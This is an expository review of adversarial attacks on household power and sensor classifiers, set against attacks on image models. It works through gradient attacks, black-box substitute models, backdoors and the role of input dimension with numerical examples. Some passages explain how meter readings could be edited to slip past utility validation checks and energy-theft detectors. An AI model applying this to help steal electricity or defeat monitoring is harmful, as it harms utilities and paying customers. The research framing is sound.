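# Adversarial attacks on household IoT classifiers that read power and sensor signals, compared with attacks on images

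## What household classifiers read, and what it means to deceive one

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. In a familiar example, someone alters a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a neural network labels it a yield sign. In homes, smart meters record how much electricity the household draws, smart plugs do the same for a single appliance, and small sensors register movement, temperature or light. Models use these signals to infer which appliances are running, whether anyone is in, or whether malware has infected a device. The same kind of attack works on these models in principle. Research is still fairly new on how hard such attacks are compared with attacks on images, and on how far results from recorded data hold in a lived-in home.

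### The signals

The basic signal is the power trace, a sequence of power readings in watts over time. Its level of detail depends on who reads it. *The UK-DALE dataset, domestic appliance-level electricity demand and whole-house demand* (2014) reports that the British smart-meter specification of the time allowed a device inside the home to request the power being drawn at that moment every ten seconds, while the stored record covered 13 months at half-hourly intervals. A 2,500-watt kettle that runs for three minutes appears in ten-second data as a block of about 18 high readings, but in half-hourly data it only raises one average by 250 watts, which many other things could also do.

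A smart plug records the power trace of a single appliance. Other sensors add slower signals. TU Delft's *About the data set* describes a typical mixture, with meter and plug readings every second, and room temperature and the occupants' locations every minute. The locations are recorded by room and come from the occupants' phones and watches.

Many classifiers receive a row of summary features instead of the sequence itself. A program computes these features, such as average power, peak power, duration and total energy, from each stretch of readings. The values in a row must satisfy feature constraints. For example, total energy equals average power times duration, so an attacker who changes only the energy value produces a row that no appliance could generate.

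### One total, many appliances

A whole-home meter reports one number at a time, and most of the interesting questions concern individual appliances. Load disaggregation, also called non-intrusive load monitoring or NILM, is the task of getting from one to the other. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence-to-point learning with neural networks for non-intrusive load monitoring*, write the problem as

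$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{I} x_{it} + u_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the total at time $t$, $x_{it}$ is the power of appliance $i$, $u_t$ is everything in the house that nobody is monitoring, and $\epsilon_t$ is measurement noise. Suppose a house has a fridge, a kettle and a background load of routers and standby lights, and ignore the noise:

| Watts | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
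| Fridge | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Kettle | 0 | 2,040 | 0 |
| Background | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total at the meter | 240 | 2,280 | 240 |

The model receives the bottom row and has to recover the rows above it. Arithmetic alone cannot do this, because 2,280 watts fits a 2,130-watt kettle with the fridge off just as well. Prior knowledge of how appliances behave narrows the choice. Zhang's group inspected their trained networks and found that the networks had learned sharp changes in the total, typical power levels and typical running times, all of which an attacker can target.

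Disaggregation models are either on/off classifiers, which output a label for each appliance, or power estimators, which output watts. The sequence-to-point model of Zhang and colleagues is a power estimator. It takes a window of 599 readings, about an hour at one reading every six seconds, and estimates the appliance's power at the window's midpoint. The window then slides forward by one reading, so each reading enters 599 overlapping windows. An edit that helps the attacker in one window may have no effect on the next or work against the attack there, a problem that doesn't arise with a still photograph.

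An estimator becomes a classifier when a threshold is applied to its power estimates, and researchers set different thresholds. Zhang's group used 2,000 watts for a kettle and 50 for a fridge. *On the Sensitivity of Deep Load Disaggregation to Adversarial Attacks* (Bousbiat, Himeur and colleagues, 2023) used 500 and 10 for the same appliances. A kettle estimated at 1,200 watts counts as off under the first rule and on under the second, so the same attack could succeed in one study and fail in the other.

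### What counts as a small change

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a model to a wrong answer. The perturbation is whatever the attacker adds to the input. The budget is the largest perturbation allowed, and it means little without a measure of size and a unit.

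Two measures of an attack's size are most common. The maximum-change measure, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single reading. The Euclidean measure, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker shifts each of three readings by 30 watts, the maximum change is 30 watts and the Euclidean size is about 52. If the attacker shifts all 599 readings of a window by 30 watts, the maximum is still 30, but the Euclidean size grows to about 734. Models usually work on rescaled readings, and papers often state budgets on that scale. Bousbiat and colleagues test budgets of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.25 without giving a unit, so a reader cannot tell how many watts the attacker added or removed.

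A change to an image counts as small if a person looking at the picture would not notice it. That test is of little use for power traces, which hardly anyone looks at. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, a review of attacks on power-system models, point out that an attacker must also get past automatic error checks and respect physical limits. Their list of differences from images needs some care when applied to homes. A household's total power can jump by two kilowatts between one reading and the next when someone switches on a kettle, so their claim that power data must change slowly because of inertia is reasonable for a regional grid but not for a single home.

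### Computing the perturbation

The standard recipe uses the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient gives, for every reading, how fast the loss rises as that reading goes up. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which moves each reading by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

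Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the budget in the maximum-change measure.

The three readings in the table are enough to work one step. Take a simple on/off classifier that checks whether the middle reading stands more than 2,000 watts above the average of its neighbours. Its score and its probability of "kettle on" are

$$s = x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_3) - 2000, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.05\,s}}$$

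The trace (240, 2,280, 240) gives a score of 40 and a probability of 0.88, so the classifier correctly outputs "on". With $-\log p$ as the loss, the gradient is about (+0.003, −0.006, +0.003) per watt. The method uses only the signs of the gradient, so with a budget of 30 watts it raises the first and third readings by 30 watts and lowers the second by 30, giving (270, 2,250, 270). The score falls to −20 and the probability to 0.27, so the classifier no longer detects the kettle.

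Random noise of the same size would probably have failed, because only this one of the eight ways to move three readings up or down by 30 watts each flips the label. The example also makes the attack look easier than it often is, since the kettle's power was just above the threshold. For a 2,500-watt kettle, the attacker would have to change every reading by more than 250 watts. The dimension of the input matters because longer windows give the attacker more readings to change.

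For a classifier as simple as this one, the single step is the best possible attack within the budget, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression in general. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, and one large step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recommend many smaller steps, a method known as projected gradient descent:

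$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every perturbation within the budget, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any input outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. With steps of 10 watts, the kettle trace reaches (270, 2,250, 270) after three rounds. A fourth step would move it to (280, 2,240, 280), and the projection would move it back.

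Mądry's group restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Withstanding only the one-step method is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. The group tested handwritten digits and small photographs, so their results don't show whether the losses would cluster as tightly around a power trace.

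An attacker makes a digital edit by changing the recorded numbers after the meter has taken its measurement. A physical change alters the load itself, which the meter then measures correctly. For the kettle, the attacker must make the house draw 30 watts more before and after the boil and 30 watts less during it. The reduction is harder because it requires either switching off a suitable load that was already running or using a battery to supply the difference.

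### What the attacker knows

The gradient depends on $\theta$, which the owner of a model normally keeps private. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. White-box tests measure the worst case and don't predict what a burglar can do.

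Black-box attackers can still use gradients if they train a model of their own. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this to attack an image classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online. They collected a small set of inputs, labeled them using the target's outputs, and trained a substitute model on the results. They then generated new inputs in the directions where the substitute's output changed fastest, labeled those the same way, retrained the substitute, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they used the substitute to compute perturbations, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the perturbed images.

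An attack transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one used to compute it. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the two models having similar boundaries between classes, and found that the gradients of the substitute and target models were correlated. Attacks can also transfer between different types of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the method to pairs that include support vector machines and decision trees, and reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on an Amazon system and 88.94% on a Google one after 800 queries.

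An attacker can pay to query an online image service and use the results to build a substitute model. This may not be possible with a disaggregation model on a utility's server, because the utility may not allow outside queries. *Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the attacker trains a separate disaggregation model and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the target. This is plausible because public household recordings are available for training, but success depends on how closely those homes resemble the target's.

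### Trained models, training data and backdoors

The attacks described so far, usually called evasion, change the model's input and leave the model itself alone. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing and later misclassifies unaltered readings. For example, someone with access to a vendor's training set could relabel kettle traces as microwave traces.

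Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker adds a pattern to the training data, such as three short pulses from a lamp, and labels it "nobody home". The trained model behaves normally until those pulses appear in a live trace, and then it predicts "nobody home". The evidence on household signals mostly concerns evasion, where the attacker doesn't need to take part in building the model.

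### Who would want a wrong answer

An intruder might use household data to learn whether anyone is home, which Kolter and Johnson warned in *REDD* is easy to determine from real-time power readings. For this, the burglar needs the model to be accurate. Deception is useful when a model's occupancy estimate controls something, such as an alarm, and the intruder wants the model to mistake their presence for an empty house or an ordinary evening. Bousbiat and colleagues raise the possibility of misleading occupancy detection at chosen times, but they did not test it.

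To lower their bills, electricity thieves can tamper physically or launch a cyber-attack on the data that the meter reports, according to *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025). The crudest data attack multiplies every reading by a number below one. Machine-learning classifiers that look for such fraud are common, according to *EnThM* (2026), so a careful thief needs readings that are low but look ordinary. *SearchFromFree* (2020) addresses this problem in its work on adversarial measurements against theft detectors. Because the thief needs a lower total, many perturbations are unsuitable, including the one above that hid the kettle but added 30 watts overall.

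An attacker who put malware on a camera or thermostat would want its activity to look like normal operation. The precedents come from other kinds of detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that evaded detectors of malicious programs and of malware's network traffic, and they stress that these were demonstrations by researchers. In one case, real attackers targeting a detector of phishing web pages used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no optimisation. Criminals who target household devices may be equally unsophisticated.

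Unlike the other attackers, the householder can fairly claim to be the victim. Someone who does not want a utility or an eavesdropper to learn when they cook or sleep may want disaggregation to fail. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) shows continuing interest in this use. Work by He and colleagues adds a condition that an honest customer would accept, which is that the changes must sum to zero so that the bill stays correct. In the kettle example, changes of +15, −30 and +15 watts meet this condition and still lower the score from 40 to −5. However, a customer who can rewrite meter readings at will can also steal electricity, so a utility seems unlikely to allow it. Changing the real load, for instance with a battery, avoids this objection.

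### Two datasets and two error measures

Much of the experimental work on disaggregation relies on two public datasets, UK-DALE and REDD. UK-DALE covers five British homes, with readings every six seconds from plug-in monitors on individual appliances. One house had been recorded for 655 days by the time of publication, and the other four for several months each. REDD comes from the Boston area. By June 2011, Kolter and Johnson had a combined 119 days of data from ten homes, with separate readings for the whole home, individual circuits and some plugs. Later studies typically use six or fewer of these homes. Both datasets supply the true power of each appliance, which is needed to score a disaggregation model, but they cover few homes. An image benchmark can offer tens of thousands of separate pictures, while a result on UK-DALE reflects at most five households, however many windows of data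 it uses.

For power estimators the usual score is the mean absolute error, the average gap in watts between the estimate $\hat{y}_t$ and the true power $y_t$ over $T$ readings:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\hat{y}_t - y_t|$$

On a UK-DALE house it had not been trained on, the sequence-to-point model of Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had an average error of 7.4 watts for the kettle and 20.9 for the fridge. The kettle figure is less impressive than it looks, because a kettle is off nearly all day. If it draws 2,500 watts for 15 minutes a day, a model that always outputs zero has an average error of only 26 watts. An attack that hides every boil can therefore raise the average error by only a small amount.

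On/off classifiers call for the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "on" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true "on" periods that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}$$

A model that finds 80 of 100 kettle boils and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 of 0.8. If an attack hides 60 of the 80 and leaves the false alarms alone, precision falls to 0.5, recall to 0.2 and F1 to about 0.29. The F1 calculation excludes the long hours of correct "off" labels, so the hidden boils lower F1 sharply but barely change the mean absolute error. However, F1 does not change if the estimate for a boil falls from 2,400 watts to 600, because 600 watts still counts as "on" with a 500-watt threshold.

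## What mathematics predicts about power traces, tables and images

The kettle trace had three readings, but real inputs have far more. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist partly because each input contains many values. If they are right, household models should be harder to attack than image models, because their inputs are much shorter. The argument can be checked by hand, but later work has weakened it considerably.

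### The linear argument

Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $s = w \cdot x + b$, and let the attacker change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. The fast gradient sign method picks the direction of each change from the sign of its weight, so that all the changes push the score the same way. The score then moves by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

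where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The kettle classifier has weights of −½, 1 and −½, whose absolute values add up to 2. A 30-watt budget therefore moves its score by 60, which is the drop from 40 to −20 in the worked example.

As the number of inputs grows, the limit on each change stays the same, but an attack can move the score further. Random noise gains much less from the extra inputs, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ typically move the score by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so choosing the signs carefully moves it about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far.

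Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An hour of power readings at one per minute is 60 numbers. Suppose both models have weights with an average magnitude of 0.01, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can then move the image score by about 15 and the power score by 0.006, roughly 2,500 times less. Choosing whether to raise or lower each input, instead of adding random noise of the same size, increases the effect by a factor of up to 388 for the image and up to 8 for the hour of readings.

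Goodfellow's group based $\epsilon$ on the sensor's precision. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should ignore smaller changes. Changing every pixel by about this much made GoogLeNet, an image network, mislabel a photograph. For a meter that reports whole watts, the equivalent $\epsilon$ is about one watt. That would move the kettle score by 2, which can change the label only for a kettle within two watts of the threshold.

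### Why length alone predicts little

The comparison assumed equal weights in both models, but there is no reason to expect that. Suppose a classifier detects an electric heater by checking whether average power over an hour exceeds 1,000 watts. With minute readings it has 60 weights of 1/60, and with one-second readings it has 3,600 weights of 1/3,600. The weights add up to 1 either way, so an attacker who can change each reading by up to 30 watts can move the average by up to 30 watts, however many readings there are.

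Neural networks fall between this case and the original argument. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that developers normally set a network's initial weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The score then moves in proportion to $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, which cuts the predicted gap between the image and the hour of readings from a factor of 2,500 to about 50. They proved the square-root rule for many kinds of untrained network and found that it roughly held after training. Strong regularisation, which penalises a model for reacting sharply to its inputs, weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

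The attacker also has to overcome the original score, which may grow with the input too. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave the classifier over 50 times as many inputs. Making it mislabel 99% of the digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs barely reduced the change needed per pixel.

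These two results are compatible. When weights are random, the inputs' contributions to the original score largely cancel, so a coordinated attack easily outweighs them. If training has aligned the weights with a real difference between the classes, as in the kettle and heater classifiers, the contributions add up and the margin grows as fast as the attack's effect. A deep network may rely on both strong cues and many weak ones, and the mix cannot be inferred from its input length.

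Rescaling also makes budgets hard to compare. A budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale means 100 watts if the developer divided the readings by 10,000, but 30 watts if the divisor was 3,000. Neither wattage has a natural equivalent in pixel brightness.

The linear argument is also only approximate for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, more than paths in random directions did. The linear argument therefore does not fully explain why gradient attacks still work on such networks.

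### Is dimension the cause at all?

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used geometry to prove a result that holds for any classifier. If a class of images is spread widely enough through the space of possible images, almost every image in the class is either already misclassified or close to an input that is. Real images are much less spread out than this requires, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

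To isolate the effect of dimension, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the allowed perturbation grows in step with the image. Ordinarily trained classifiers still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to weak training. They then compared enlarged digits (3,136 inputs) with small colour photographs (3,072 inputs). The photographs were far easier to attack, and they concluded that the complexity of the data mattered more than its dimension.

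Sampling a steady load more often is similar to copying pixels in an image. A fridge that draws 90 watts for ten minutes produces ten identical readings at one per minute and 600 at one per second. By this reasoning, faster sampling should not make a fridge detector fundamentally harder to defend, though a detector trained in the ordinary way might still become less robust.

The largest recent test found that larger images clearly needed smaller changes per pixel for an attack to succeed. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For the most robust models, the mean squared change needed for 90% success fell by a factor of between 6 and just over 20. The square root of that, the typical change per pixel, fell by a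 factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5, while the square-root rule predicts about 6. For an undefended network that identified which AI generator had made a picture, it fell by a factor of about 11, more than the rule predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

Other researchers think a different dimension matters. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes the weakness to the gap between the number of input values and the number of independent ways the data vary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces attacks to features that share too few dimensions inside the network. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), more robust image models assign each class to a region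 of lower dimension. All this evidence comes from images, and the length of a power trace is not enough to calculate any of these quantities.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker who edits an image must keep each value between 0 and 255 and within the budget. Household data come with more rules:

| | Colour image | Power trace | Row of summary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 to 255 for every value | Zero up to the limit of the main fuse | Different for each feature |
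| Units | One brightness scale | Watts | Watts, minutes, kilowatt-hours, counts |
| Links between values | Neighbours look alike, but no rule binds them | Neighbours depend on which appliances are running | Exact arithmetic |
| Totals | None | Should match the meter's running total and the bill | Should match the other features |

The floor at zero matters most for a smart plug, because the reading is already zero while the appliance is off and the attacker can only add power. If half of the total weight is on readings that the attacker would need to lower, the attacker loses half the movement calculated in the linear argument. A whole-home meter rarely reads zero, and with solar panels its net reading can even be negative.

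A single perturbation budget is meaningless when features have different units. A budget of 30 is modest for readings in watts, but in a row of mixed features it would also allow a change of 30 kilowatt-hours, which is several days' electricity for a typical British home. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides each change by how much that feature normally varies. This puts the changes on a common scale, but it doesn't keep the features consistent with each other.

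*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, describes such rules as absent or less explicit in image classification, so image attacks don't enforce them. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unmodified image attack on a table left about 800 altered rows at each value of one category field, a distribution quite unlike that of the original data.

Constraints cannot help an attacker who searches perfectly, because they only remove options. How much they weaken the attack depends on the model. The zero-sum billing rule reduces the largest drop in the kettle score from 60 to 45. The same rule stops the attack on the heater classifier entirely, because that classifier uses only the average, which a zero-sum edit cannot change.

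### Imperceptible to whom?

Hardly anyone looks at a power trace, so a change to one counts as imperceptible if it passes whatever automatic checks exist. These checks may test for quite different things.

Draft rules from the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, give examples of checks on meter data. The draft is undated but refers to January 1998. One check compares the sum of the interval readings with the change in the meter's running total and allows only a small difference. A spike check fails a day's highest reading if it is more than 2.8 times the third highest. A high/low check flags a month whose average daily use differs by more than 50% from the same month a year earlier. Oracle's *Configuring VEE Rules* describes similar spike and high/low checks in current software, but a product manual doesn't show whether a given utility has turned them on.

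If a thief cuts every interval reading by 40% and real use hasn't changed, the readings pass the high/low check in this draft. They would fail the sum check unless the attack also altered the running total. An extra 30 watts around the clock would add only 0.72 kilowatt-hours a day, too little to fail the high/low check in most homes. A person looks at the data only after a check has failed, and may then compare similar days or phone the customer.

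An anomaly detector, which learns what normal data look like, can be much stricter. Suppose two neighbouring readings each vary by about 100 watts (one standard deviation) and have a correlation of 0.99. Raising both by 30 watts has the same maximum and Euclidean size as raising one by 30 and lowering the other by 30. The Mahalanobis distance, which He, Ouyang and colleagues use to measure how unusual a change is, takes the correlation into account:

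$$d(\delta) = \sqrt{\delta^{\top} V^{-1} \delta}$$

Here $V$ is the table of variances and covariances. The distance is 0.3 for the first change and 4.2 for the second, so the second looks 14 times as suspicious even though both have the same budget. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) likewise found that standard gradient attacks on tables often produce statistical outliers.

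He, Ouyang and colleagues list seven properties of an imperceptible change to a table. It should be small, alter few features, fit the overall distribution and avoid features that barely vary. It should also leave fixed attributes unchanged, keep values possible and preserve the relationships between features. For time series, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, train a second network to recognise attacked inputs and count an attack as concealed when that network fails to detect it. Both definitions are more useful than a visual test, but they measure concealment from a particular detector, and even a crude edit goes unnoticed if the household system has no detector.

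### Changing the numbers and changing the house

An attacker who edits a row of summary features directly may set them to values that no power trace could produce, even if those values satisfy the obvious arithmetic constraints.

Ten one-minute readings can have a minimum of 100 watts, an average of 300, a peak of 2,000 and an energy of 50 watt-hours. Raising only the minimum to 150 watts produces a row of features that no trace can have. The ten readings must add up to 3,000 watts, and the peak accounts for 2,000 of that, so the other nine would have to average about 111 watts, which is below the stated minimum. The row still passes every obvious check, because the energy equals average power times duration and the average lies between the minimum and the peak.

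Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analyzed this difficulty for malicious Android apps in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. In what they call the inverse feature-mapping problem, the attacker knows which feature values would fool the model but not how to build a real object that has them. Changing a real object also has side effects. Adding one piece of code to an app can require adding others, which alter more features and may help or hurt the attack.

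A physical change can sometimes have the same effect as a digital edit without making the same changes to the readings. To hide the kettle, a householder could switch on a 60-watt lamp before and after the boil and leave it off during it. The meter would then read (300, 2,280, 300), and the score would fall to −20, as it does with the digital edit. But the lamp uses extra electricity, and a light sensor in the room would detect it. If the lamp is left on during the boil by mistake, all three readings rise equally and the score returns to 40.

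Pierazzi's group proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the same constraints. A successful feature attack is therefore necessary for an attack on the real object, but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can produce any permitted feature change in the real object. This is roughly true of someone who can set each pixel of an image file, and also true of someone who controls the stored readings given to a model that uses the trace directly, but not of someone who can only switch appliances on and off. If no feature attack exists under one set of constraints, one may still exist under looser ones, so a laboratory test with a 30-watt budget does not cover an attacker who can turn on a two-kilowatt heater.

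### Predictions for the experiments

Short windows should be harder to attack than long ones. A fair test would vary only the number of readings and keep the task, the accuracy and the attack budget in watts the same. Comparing unrelated datasets of different lengths would be weak evidence, because their complexity differs too. Going from minute to one-second readings multiplies the inputs by 60, so the square-root rule predicts that the necessary change per reading falls by a factor of nearly 8, while Tanay and Griffin's argument predicts almost no fall. Very short inputs might be an exception. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally declined as images grew, but that under most attacks it was also worse for very small images.

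Constraints on an attack should lower its success rate by an amount that depends on the model. If the attack must keep total energy fixed, models that rely on the shape of a trace, such as the kettle classifier, should lose only part of their vulnerability, while models that rely on total energy should lose nearly all of it. If adding constraints appears to raise the success rate, the search used for the unconstrained attack was probably poor.

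Attacks should be easier where checking is weak than the full list of constraints suggests. The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) notes that automated systems or experts often easily detect changes that break the rules between features. This depends, however, on someone running the relevant check. For example, an edit that adds and subtracts 30 watts in alternate minutes does not look like any household appliance, but it adds up to zero over a half-hour billing interval, so it would pass the sum, spike and high/low checks in the California draft.

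## Edited meter readings against classifiers that say which appliance is on

Most of the evidence on fooling household on/off classifiers comes from two black-box attacks. In both, the researchers digitally edited recorded meter readings and counted how often the target model's label changed. Wang and Srikantha (2021), in *Stealthy Black-Box Attacks on Deep Learning Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Models*, copied the target by querying it. Singh and Sikdar (2022), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Classifiers in IoT Applications*, trained a substitute model on recordings from the same dataset as the target. Their success rates range from about 16% to 82%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how much help they gave the attacker.

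### Copying a classifier with made-up hours

Wang and Srikantha attacked a classifier that takes an hour of whole-home power readings, one per minute, and outputs whether each of six appliances was running in the last minute. They targeted only its output for the furnace. They trained one version on two years of readings from a single house in British Columbia and another on six months of readings from 25 homes in the United States. Wang's master's thesis, *Deep Learning on Smart Meter Data* (2020), presents both the classifier and the attack. The attack algorithm does not use the classifier's internals, but Wang designed both, so knowing those internals could have helped with choices such as the size of the substitute model.

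The attacker starts without any data. Someone copying a model that reads handwritten digits can write a few digits, but hardly anyone could write down a plausible hour of household power with the furnace on. Wang and Srikantha therefore made up five hours out of ten-minute blocks and had the target label them:

| Made-up hour | Power in each block (kW) | British Columbia target | US target |
|---|---|---|---|
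| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | off | off |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | off | on |
| 3 | 4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5, 5.5 | on | on |
| 4 | 10, 0.5, 0, 1, 1.5, 3 | on | off |
| 5 | 2, 10, 8, 1, 1.5, 7 | on | on |

These hours of meter readings didn't come from a real house, so their labels are neither right nor wrong. The two target classifiers disagree on two of the five hours. This doesn't matter to the attacker, who only needs to find where the target classifier switches from one label to the other.

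The researchers trained a first substitute, a plain feed-forward network, on the five labelled hours. They then moved each trace step by step in the direction that lowered the substitute's probability for the trace's current label:

$$v \leftarrow \alpha v + \lambda \nabla_x \hat{f}_y(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x - v$$

Here $\hat{f}_y(x)$ is the substitute's probability for the current label $y$, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\alpha$, typically 0.9, is the fraction of the previous step carried over. If the gradient stays the same, the second step is 1.9 times as long as the first and the third is 2.7 times as long. When the substitute's label changed, the researchers sent the new trace to the target for labelling, added it to the training set and retrained the substitute. Each trace can yield one new trace per round, so five traces can grow to 1,280 in eight rounds.

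The older method of Papernot's group takes a single step of fixed size instead. The best substitute Wang and Srikantha built that way agreed with the target on 78% of test traces. They explain that an appliance like the furnace is off more than 90% of the time, so small steps never leave the "off" traces and large ones overshoot the boundary. Their own method reached 92.99% agreement with the British Columbia target after 1,210 queries. Half the test traces were "on" and half "off", so a substitute that always output "off" would have scored 50%. Using the target's probabilities instead of its labels did not help; agreement was 90.79% after 2,174 queries. The model trained on 25 homes was harder to copy, with 83.88% agreement after 2,816 queries.

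At one query per minute, 1,210 queries take about 20 hours. Wang and Srikantha take that rate from Trickl, an app by the Ontario utility London Hydro whose appliance detection was not yet in full use. But an app that labels the customer's own readings might not accept a made-up hour of readings that starts at 10 kW and drops to zero. If the attacker had to wait for real readings, consecutive hours would share 59 of their 60 values, and each query would reveal much less about the target.

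### A limit that grows with the reading

With the substitute trained, the attacker edits real traces. Wang and Srikantha repeatedly moved each trace in the direction that raised the substitute's loss, and kept every reading within a fixed ratio $r$ of its original value:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le r\,x_i$$

For a short trace and $r = 0.2$, the limit works like this:

| kW | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
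|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Lowest allowed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 3.2 |
| Highest allowed | 0 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 4.8 |

A 0.5 kW reading can change by up to 0.1 kW, and a zero reading cannot change. This limit prevents the attacker from creating negative power readings, which a utility would spot at once, or adding a load where the meter recorded none.

But it allows large changes at the peaks. In the kettle trace of (240, 2,280, 240) watts, a ratio of 0.2 lets the attacker cut the middle reading by 456 watts and raise its neighbours by 48 each. The kettle score then falls from 40 to −464, compared with −20 under the 30-watt budget. A ratio of 0.016 would be enough to hide this kettle. Hiding a 2,500-watt kettle on the same background would take a ratio of about 0.17, still within the limit.

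Wang and Srikantha also used the gradient itself, not just its signs, so readings with more influence on the output change more. This tends to leave unimportant readings almost untouched, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes all 60 by the same amount.

### Hiding a furnace and inventing one

As Wang and Srikantha loosened the ratio limit, their success rate at making the substitute classify a running furnace as "off" came close to 100%. Their success rate at making it classify an idle furnace as "on" also rose but stayed lower. Their explanation is that "off" traces are more varied than "on" traces, which resemble each other, so an "off" trace needs a larger change to cross the decision boundary.

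The ratio limit probably contributes as well. Suppose the rest of the house draws 0.5 kW and the furnace adds 0.6 kW, the figure that Wang and Srikantha use in a cost example. To remove the furnace completely, the attacker must cut 1.1 kW to 0.5, a change of 55%. To insert one, the attacker must raise 0.5 kW to 1.1, a change of 120%. With a background load $b$ and a furnace load $f$, the two ratios are

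$$r_{\text{hide}} = \frac{f}{b+f}, \qquad r_{\text{invent}} = \frac{f}{b}$$

and hiding always needs the smaller one. An edit can flip the label without removing or inserting the whole load, but the imbalance still works in the same direction. It shrinks when the house is busy. If other appliances draw 3 kW, a ratio of 0.2 is enough to insert the whole furnace, and 0.17 is enough to remove it.

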